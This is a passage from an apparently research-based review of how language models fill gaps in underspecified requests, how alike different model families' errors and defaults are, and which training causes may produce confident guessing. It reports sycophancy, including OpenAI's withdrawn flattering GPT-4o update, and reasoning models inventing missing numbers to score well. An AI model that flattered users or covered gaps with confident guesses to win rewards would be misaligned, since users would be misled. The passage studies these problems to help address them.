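In practice, the two kinds of hint overlap, since a manager who wants good news may prefer the comparison that provides it. To help separate inference from sycophancy, we can also look at whether the model discloses its choice and what it does when the hint conflicts with the evidence. A model that writes "Sales rose 4% on the previous month, though they are down 3% on last year" gives the manager what she hoped for without misleading her. If every earlier report in the company's files compares sales with the previous year, a model that infers well will do the same, whatever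 the manager hopes to hear.

A user's mild disagreement is almost no evidence about what drives climate change, so it did not justify the leaning in the UNESCO results. ChatGPT's reply to Harry Smith disclosed more, since it included a warning, but its recommendation still moved towards unreliable sources. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested rarely disclosed their assumptions, but the experiment did not vary what the user wanted, so those undisclosed guesses may not have leaned towards it.

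### How much of the evidence is direct

Very little of the evidence that models fill gaps to please the user is direct. The Global Witness test varied the user and kept the request fixed, but on a tiny scale. Dubois and colleagues carefully varied the user's commitment, but they scored agreeableness rather than which reading the model chose. The studies of false premises used requests that contain a mistake, which only partly overlap with underspecified requests. All the other evidence, including the large studies by Cheng and colleagues and by University College London, comes from conversations about conduct or settled facts, so applying it to gaps in specifications is an extrapolation.

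The extrapolation is reasonable for requests in which the user hopes for a particular result, such as data analysis, reviews of a business plan or questions about a diagnosis the user already believes. It is much weaker for ordinary programming, where users seldom hope for one output over another. If a user asks for the largest value in a mixed list and says they expect 5, that expectation is useful evidence of what they mean. None of these studies kept the gap in a programming task fixed and varied only what the user hoped to hear. There is therefore much stronger evidence that models fill gaps in programming requests confidently than that they fill them to please the user.

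## How alike the errors and defaults of different families are

Most of the evidence on whether different families guess alike comes from the mistakes models make in exams. Researchers have also compared families on open-ended writing, conflicts between values and, much less often, incomplete tasks.

### Why raw agreement misleads

If two models each answer 90% of an exam correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, so they will agree at least that often, as Goel and colleagues point out. If each were right only half the time, they would both be right on 25%. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy, and two accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated.

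Kim and colleagues get around this by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. They count how often the two models chose the same wrong answer and compare the result with random choice. On a question with *k* options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will match with probability

1 / (*k* − 1)

which is one third when there are four options.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so two students working independently would also choose the same wrong answer more often than the formula predicts. A mistake in the answer key also inflates the match rate, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing an error.

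### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues took the exam answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. The last three rows of the table are regression estimates of how much each factor adds when the others stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
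| Rate expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | (no data) |
| Added when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Almost every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than random choice predicts. Having the same developer makes two models only slightly more alike. On Helm, choosing a checker from another company would lower the rate of shared wrong answers by about two percentage points, while choosing two very accurate models would raise it by more than 13. A team that picks the best available writer and checker is therefore likely to end up with two models that make similar mistakes.

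Models sold by different companies may still be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

The resume ratings, which leave more room for judgement, show a similar pattern. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between their differences from the human ratings was about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Having the same developer made no clear difference to the correlation.

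### A score that adjusts for chance

Agreement on wrong answers leaves out how often two models fail the same questions in the first place. Goel and colleagues designed a score, called CAPA, that covers both. It compares the observed agreement, *c*_obs, with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, *c*_exp:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. In the simplest version, which uses only each model's chosen answer, the expected agreement for models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on questions with *k* options is

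*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

Suppose that two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on ten, and they choose the same wrong answer on six of those ten. They therefore agree on 76 questions, while the formula gives 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653 for unrelated models. The score is

κ = (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.31

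Unrelated models would both be wrong on only four questions, so part of this score comes from failing the same questions and part from choosing the same wrong options. Two unrelated models that are each right 95% of the time agree on about 90 questions out of 100 but score 0.

The full version uses probabilities instead of chosen answers. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. This takes into account that a model split 51 to 49 between two options is very close to one split 49 to 51, even though their top answers differ.

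It also makes the score sensitive to confidence. If two models always choose the same answer as each other on two-option questions and are right 80% of the time, they score 0.03 when both give their chosen answers a probability of 60%, and 0.53 when both give them 90%. A rise in the score can therefore reflect greater confidence or more similar choices.

### Whether better models are more alike

To find out how similarity changes with capability, Goel and colleagues collected answers to two sets of difficult questions from 130 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that similarity between a model and its direct descendants would not distort the result. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so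 difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models than among models without that training. If instruction tuning makes models more confident, that could explain part of the difference. Confidence is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because Goel and colleagues found consistent results with other measures of similarity, and Kim and colleagues, using a measure that ignores probabilities, found that accurate models share more errors.

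Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated either one on frontier models from 2026. The most similar studies from 2026 use other kinds of tasks, and their results are mixed.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and the average correlation hardly changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The paper calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". It gives a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Surprising events also cause shared errors among forecasters who think differently. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two people who answer "50%" to every question have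 perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. Their accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%. After a correction for how common each feature is, the four models' biases were almost the same in direction and size. Without the correction, their error rates were less alike.

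The results in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fit the trend less well. Claude and Gemini performed best on its 62 tasks, and their deviation scores had a correlation of 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among a cluster of weaker models. One pair can't overturn a trend across 130 models, but it shows that two strong models from different developers can fail on different tasks.

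### Open-ended answers

Open-ended requests, such as one for a slogan, resemble gaps in a specification more than exam questions do, because they allow several acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 such requests from real conversations and collected 50 replies to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They compared replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and very similar texts received similarity scores close to 1.

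Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose average similarity was 0.81, both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page, but this is weak evidence about different families.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified different ideas. Two models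 can therefore score 0.71 while giving quite different answers.

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-request pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported, so some excess similarity remained. But that 61% comes from repeated replies by individual models, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that families resemble each other.

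Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 50 from each model. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Across the topics, each topic's most common idea accounted for about 48% of the replies that a judge model could classify, which is still a strong shared default.

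People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people. It found that models' replies to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. This is evidence that models really are alike, at least in creative work.

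These defaults are fairly easy to shift. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by asking for a metaphor unlike the one most models would produce, and the most effective wordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and a larger share of the replies could not be classified. A user who wants a second reading of a specification might benefit as much from asking for a less obvious interpretation as from switching models, though none of these studies tested that.

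Model families also share formatting habits. *What Prompts Don't Say* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, and the rate for Meta's Llama works out to about 37%. The rates are similar, but the two models may have met different requirements.

### Conflicts between values

Some gaps require a model to decide what matters more, and the principles developers publish to guide such choices can conflict or fail to cover a case. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values. The values came from a list of 3,307 that Anthropic had compiled from conversations with Claude.

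A judge model, usually Claude, scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 models' scores. One request was about whether an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised the company's profits.

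At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. This threshold is easy to meet, because 12 models form 66 pairs and only one pair has to differ. On more than 70,000 requests, somewhat less than a quarter of all requests, the models disagreed much more widely, with some favouring a value and others opposing it.

Some of the differences corresponded to which company made the model. On the requests that produced the most disagreement, Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility and intellectual honesty, OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often emphasised emotional connection. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as the others, usually with an explanation and an alternative, while o3 had the highest rate of refusals without elaboration. Other values, such as business effectiveness and social justice,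 showed no clear pattern by company, and models from the same company sometimes differed. All the models, however, refused more often when a request involved child grooming.

Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Cases in which all five broke at least one of its principles were 5 to 13 times as common among the requests with high disagreement. Many of these requests exposed contradictions in the spec, such as a principle to assume good intentions that conflicts with a safety restriction. When principles conflict, the models seem to take fairly arbitrary positions between them.

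The three judges, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also disagreed about whether replies complied with the Model Spec, although they were all given the same text. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, Gemini accepted a reply that pushed back on the user's request, because the Model Spec allows a model to act like a conscientious employee. Claude objected that the user had only asked for a transformation of supplied text, which the Model Spec permits.

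The requests were synthetic and designed to provoke conflict, so these rates don't predict how often models would differ in ordinary use. The list of values came from Claude's conversations, and Claude did most of the judging, which may have exaggerated or hidden some differences. Even so, the study is strong evidence that similar training doesn't make every family settle an open choice in the same way.

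### The same incomplete task given to several families

Nobody seems to have given several model families the same underspecified programming tasks and counted how often they settle on the same wrong reading. Richter and Papadakis collected programs from a Claude, a GPT and a Qwen model, and running these against each other would supply much of the missing result.

The nearest direct comparison is *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), which used building instructions with some details left out. With a simulated speaker who expected listeners to fill in the details from context, GPT chose the reading that the context supported in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. If all three received the same instructions, they all chose that reading in at least 79% of cases, because their departures from it add up to only 20.8%.

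So families can fill a gap the same way most of the time, but in this case they agreed because they all understood the speaker. When another speaker meant the instructions literally, the models still leaned towards the contextual reading, though less consistently. That looks more like a shared misreading, but it depends on the speaker breaking an ordinary convention of conversation.

The findings for data analysis are different. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) had two Claude and two Qwen models test hypotheses on three datasets. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate, but let the models decide how to clean the data, which other variables to include and which statistical method to use.

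Across nearly 5,000 runs, the models often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, even after a Claude auditor had removed about a third of the runs as unsound. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed substantially between models on two datasets and much less on the third. Runs of the same model also differed. Human analysts also disagreed. Of the 29 teams that studied the referee data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested six models from three developers, also reports that two models can reach different conclusions from the same data.

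Two models can diverge even on a small function, which involves far fewer choices than an analysis does. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,304 programming tasks with ambiguous descriptions. One task is to write a function that removes duplicate occurrences from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the function could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or drop every number that appears twice and return 1, 3, 5. Yang and colleagues note that different models, and different runs of the same model, resolve such ambiguities differently.

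*Doc2CI* (2026) examines 86 large disagreements between models that wrote configuration files for automatic software testing. Most did not reflect a difference in ability, and some arose because the description allowed several valid configurations. The study selected cases of disagreement, so it can't show how often models choose the same reading.

A second model family can help most when it has information that the first lacks. Tang and colleagues point out that two models may be able to give different subsets of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, such as the one about the snake in *The Jungle Book*.

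Exposing a gap doesn't always require a different model family, however. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a HumanEval task about whether one word, or a rotation of it, occurs inside another. The task description doesn't cover an empty word. Qwen3.6-Flash handled this case consistently within each of two languages, but usually answered "true" in one and "false" in the other. More runs in either language alone would probably have repeated the same answer, but changing the language exposed the gap.

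### What the families share

Different model families share factual errors more often than chance predicts, and among models from 2024 and early 2025, the more accurate models had more similar errors. Families also seem to share stylistic defaults, although the lack of human comparisons makes it hard to say how much of this similarity is specific to models. They often differ on value trade-offs, sometimes according to which company made them.

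It is harder to say how similarly different families interpret a task. They often agree when context makes one reading much more likely than the others, and they can diverge widely when a task leaves many reasonable choices open. The most important case for cross-checking is in between, when a short description has one reading that seems obvious but the user had another in mind, as in the mixed-list task. The families share a preference for obvious metaphors, so several of them could plausibly miss the same alternative reading, but nobody has tested this.

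## What in training could give every family the same habit

Research on causes is almost entirely about why models fill gaps without saying so, and a cause that makes every model family guess doesn't necessarily make them all guess the same thing. The evidence is strongest for scoring that gives models no credit for asking a question, and fairly strong for preference training that penalises hedged wording. Shared pretraining text and models learning from one another are also plausible causes, but researchers have hardly tested them on gaps in specifications.

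### Text that leaves out the questions

Most pretraining documents are finished products. Public code repositories, for example, contain many short descriptions followed by working functions. Programmers who first had to ask what a description meant usually did so in an office or a private message, so the training data doesn't include those conversations. AI developers also draw heavily on the same public websites and code, so their models learn many of the same conventions.

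This could explain why two families choose the same reading of "maximum value" in the mixed-list task. It explains their confidence less well, because models are often more cautious before the later stages of training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, and instruction-tuned models both used more phrases that weaken a claim than phrases that strengthen it. Models trained on human preferences used more phrases that strengthen a claim.

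*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training, which started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as they stand. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the user asks how much to give the dog, without stating its weight. A model abstains if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking about the weight or admitting that it doesn't know. Instruction fine-tuning and preference training made the models abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question. When the question lacked essential context, however, they abstained less often than the base model, and the sharpest drop came after instruction fine-tuning.

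Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the instruction data contained few examples with missing context. If almost every example pairs a complete request with a complete answer, a model has little chance to learn how to handle an incomplete request. The comparison may overstate how well the base model did, because base models often ramble and the judge model could misclassify a rambling reply as an abstention.

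If pretraining text were the main cause, base models from different developers would already choose the same readings, and they would agree most where written convention is strongest. An easy first test would be to give several base models the mixed-list task, but researchers don't appear to have run it. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity among instruction-tuned models than among base models, which suggests that later training stages also make models more alike.

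### Raters who see one reply at a time

Raters in preference training usually compare only candidate next replies, but the benefit of a clarifying question comes one turn later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models guess instead of asking. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini were given a question about football, and each assumed one meaning of the word.

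Suppose seven out of ten raters take "football" to mean soccer and three take it to mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies seven raters immediately, while a clarifying question would satisfy all ten, but only after one more exchange. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the training data will favor the soccer answer and omit what the other three raters preferred.

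Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the scoring to include the next exchange. Their method has four steps:

1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. For each question, a second model plays several users, each with a different reading in mind, and replies on their behalf.
3. The first model gives each simulated user a final answer.
4. Each question or direct answer scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and a direct answer wins any tie.

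In the football example, the direct answer would score 0.7 and a good question up to 1.0. The researchers tried this on three small models, two from Meta and one from Google, with questions from AmbigQA. They compared it with a standard reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer and is used to score replies during training. The scores below combine how many of the wanted answers a model gave with how many of its answers somebody wanted. All the models in the table asked a question every time.

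| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples of questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus scores from the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scores from the next exchange helped all three models, while the standard reward model made little difference to two of them. This shows that a reward model that scores only single replies is poor at identifying useful questions. The comparison doesn't show that such a model scores answers higher than questions, because every candidate was a question.

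The evidence about wording is more direct. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters marked down hedges but had no general preference for emphatic wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical replies. The reward models rated the version with the higher confidence score higher, whether or not the reply was good.

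Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the models it tested scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores encourages a model to drop a line such as "I have counted floats" if the reward model treats the line as a hedge. The paper also describes a correction that significantly reduced the bias in every model.

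Preference training seems to have less effect on whether a model asks for clarification. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had older models write the expert's side of real conversations between two people. The models produced 77.5% fewer clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements than the human experts. The researchers attribute part of this to preference training. But in the emotional-support conversations, a version of Mistral asked for clarification in 0.5% of messages before preference training and 0.9% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. Human supporters did so in about 3%. The model's rate of follow-up questions did fall, from 20% to 16%. After instruction fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the model already asked for clarification far less often than people did. Instruction fine-tuning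 is also the stage at which the Tülu models became worse at noticing missing context.

Preference data can teach agreement as well as confidence. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, a result that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites among its explanations of why models state falsehoods. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good.

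The episode is a documented case of a change in rewards making a widely used model more agreeable, though OpenAI changed several things at once. Because it concerns flattery in one family, it is weak evidence about how models fill gaps. Other developers who collect similar ratings would face the same pressure.

If preference training were the main cause, model families should differ according to what each developer asks its raters to value. Claude models asked clarifying questions more often in Su and Cardie's test, which would fit this, but the rates were so low that other explanations are just as good. A single developer could also break from the shared habit by having raters judge whole conversations.

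### Scores that give nothing for a question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Answering "I don't know" scores 0, so a guess with any chance of success scores higher on average, even at *p* = 0.01. A clarifying question also scores 0 when the test includes no way to get a reply.

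Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows how this changes the value of a guess. "I don't know" scores 0 throughout.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (lose 1 point) | *t* = 0.75 (lose 3 points) |
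|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

(The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

The penalty for a wrong guess would have to be large to match what many users want. If a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes and a question takes two, as in the earlier example, a right guess saves two minutes compared with asking, and a wrong one loses 28. A test that reflected those times would subtract 14 points for each wrong guess if it gave one point for each right guess and none for asking.

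Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may give partial credit. SWE-bench, one of the nine, scores a software repair by whether it passes the project's tests. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

This argument shows which strategy scores best under a scoring rule, but not how far training has pushed any model towards it. Kalai and colleagues also exclude ambiguous requests from their formal analysis. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. No one could spot the mistake from the question and answer alone. The arithmetic still applies to such requests if *p* is the chance that the scorer and the model read the request the same way.

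Coding tasks with hidden tests are a clear example. The description may leave a point open, but the tests accept only one way of settling it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training compares each attempt's score *r* with the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the group:

advantage = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the mixed-list task. Five choose the reading that the tests accept and score 1. Two choose the other reading and one asks whether floats count, so these three score 0. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing program has an advantage of about +0.77. The two failing programs and the question each have an advantage of about −1.29, so training discourages the sensible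 question as strongly as a failing program.

Over many tasks, this should also make a model's guesses more uniform. Suppose 100 tasks have the same kind of gap, the tests accept reading A in 80 of them and reading B in 20, and nothing in the descriptions shows which reading is accepted. A model that always chooses A passes 80 tasks, while one that chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time passes 68 on average (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20). Always making the same choice scores better, which may be one reason why Richter and Papadakis often got the same behaviour from ten runs in a row.

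In this way the model learns what test writers usually mean. That helps the many users who mean the same thing, but makes the model less useful to the rest. Developers who train on similar public code would also push their models towards the same conventions. The mechanism is plausible, but developers don't publish enough about their training tasks to show how often the tasks contain such gaps.

The effect on abstention is better documented. After Tülu's preference training, its developers used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models abstained less after this stage. They also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. When the researchers let one of these reasoning models,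 s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in open models from six families. Instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, whereas the reasoning versions were better at answering. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then carried on, sometimes inventing a plausible number and calculating with it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but don't express it in their replies.

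These models are all fairly small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown. If this kind of scoring is the main cause, the habit should appear in every family whose developer relies on such scoring, and should be strongest in code and mathematics, where automatic scoring is easiest. The habit should also depend little on how much damage a wrong guess would do, because a failed test scores the same whatever the stakes. Ji and colleagues found roughly that in their DevOps agents.

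### Models that learn from other models

Distillation, which means training one model on text written by another, can carry habits from one company's models to another's. DeepSeek made one of the two reasoning models in AbstentionBench this way, by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning text from its own R1 model. The resulting model abstained less than the original Llama. This might be because it picked up R1's habits, or because the training text contained too few unanswerable problems. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

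Research on clarification also uses models from one family to train models from another. Zhang, Knox and Choi had GPT-4 write the example questions they used to train the Meta and Google models. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a Qwen model to score models from Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepSeek during training. If a grader misses a certain kind of gap, its scores won't correct that problem in any model trained on them. This worry is reasonable because judge models tend to score models too highly when those models make mistakes like their own, but none of these studies measured this effect.

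Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models, so hidden signals of this kind are unlikely to make Claude resemble GPT. Visible patterns can still spread between families, because a model trained on thousands of answers that never mention an assumption can learn to leave assumptions out, whoever wrote the answers.

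If distillation were an important cause, families would resemble each other most where one had learned from the other, and a family with an independent history would differ from the rest. This is hard to test from outside because developers of closed models rarely disclose which models supplied their training text or graded their replies.

### Training a model to ask

If training causes the habit, different training should weaken it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 8B to ask questions about underspecified software problems. They took real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-5 remove one to three kinds of information from each, such as error messages, expected behaviour or software versions. Removing this information reduced a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% on a sample of 700 reports.

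The researchers first estimated which missing information mattered most. Error messages came out on top, although the estimates were too imprecise for a firm ranking. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples and used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 problem reports. Rewarding the model for solved tasks would have been too expensive, because each attempt would have needed a full run of the coding agent. Instead, the reward averaged four scores:

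- the share of questions that the report had not already answered;
- the share that were specific, and not generic or near-duplicates;
- the share that a user could answer, judged by whether the full report contained the answer;
- the importance of the kind of information each question asked for.

If a set of questions scored too low on an early measure, it received no points on the later ones. This kept the model from earning points for questions that were easy to answer only because the report had already answered them.

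To test the result, the researchers passed each model's questions to GPT-5, which played the user and had the full report. A separate coding agent, the same ByteDance model every time, then attempted the task using GPT-5's answers.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved (%) | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B after fine-tuning only | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
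| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody (agent had the full report) | 41.6 | 0 |

The trained model's questions recovered three quarters of the lost performance. It beat GPT-5 by three tasks out of 250, so the two were about equally useful, but the small model asked 41% fewer questions. Almost all of its gain came from reinforcement learning. Before that, when it had only been fine-tuned on examples, it tended to ask for details the report already contained.

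This shows that a changed reward can teach a small model to ask good questions. It's weaker evidence that training can remove a habit of guessing, because the model's only job was to ask. On one problem it did ask no questions, while all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable and all of GPT-5 Nano's were redundant. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this was a by-product of the penalties for poor questions rather than a learned policy about when to stay silent. The simulated user also had the full report, whereas real users may not know exactly what is missing, and most have less patience for questions.

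For the habit itself, the better evidence comes from training in which the model has to choose. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Their reward was

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *accuracy* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Accuracy is 1 if the model correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. *n* is the number of sentences in the model's reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model first identifies a missing number in sentence 5. If it stops there and abstains, it scores 1. If it continues for 15 more sentences, it scores 0.625 if it then abstains and 0.125 if it invents an answer.

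The models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, or 14.7% according to the abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. A simpler reward for accuracy alone also increased abstention, with a similarly small loss of accuracy on answerable questions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from counting an abstention as correct, which most benchmarks don't do. The gains could be smaller in ordinary use, because the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions and the prompt warned the models that information might be missing.

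Learning when to ask a clarifying question seems to be harder than learning how to ask one. Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models that could either ask or answer. Their Llama 2 version answered 44% of the questions directly, but its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was better at choosing to answer directly when a question was clear and its answer would have been right. A developer who rewarded a model just for asking questions could end up with one that asks too many and still misses the gaps users care about.

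### Whether people would guess the same

Alternatively, if filling gaps is competent inference, families may agree without any of these causes, simply because they all estimate the most likely reading of a specification well.

This may well explain many of the readings that families share, but it can't easily explain the changes during training. A reasoning model and the instruction-tuned model it was built from have learned from the same pretraining text, so they should have learned similar things about what people usually mean, yet the reasoning model abstains less. Some of the unanswerable questions also have no most likely reading. For example, no convention supplies the number of students on a campus when a mathematics problem leaves it out.

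Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the models with people on a small set of such questions. The 83 participants who passed an attention check recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance would predict, and every reasoning model abstained less reliably than they did. The comparison favours the people, though, because they saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free replies. Su and Cardie found that models, too, recognise far more ambiguity when asked to judge it.

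People sometimes answered the unanswerable questions, often because they had made an assumption. Tsvilodub and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked to name the prime minister and names their own country's. Two people from different countries would make different assumptions, and comparing their answers would show that the question was incomplete. The models more often supplied a typical value for a missing number. Two models that have read much the same text could easily supply similar values, though the study did not check this.

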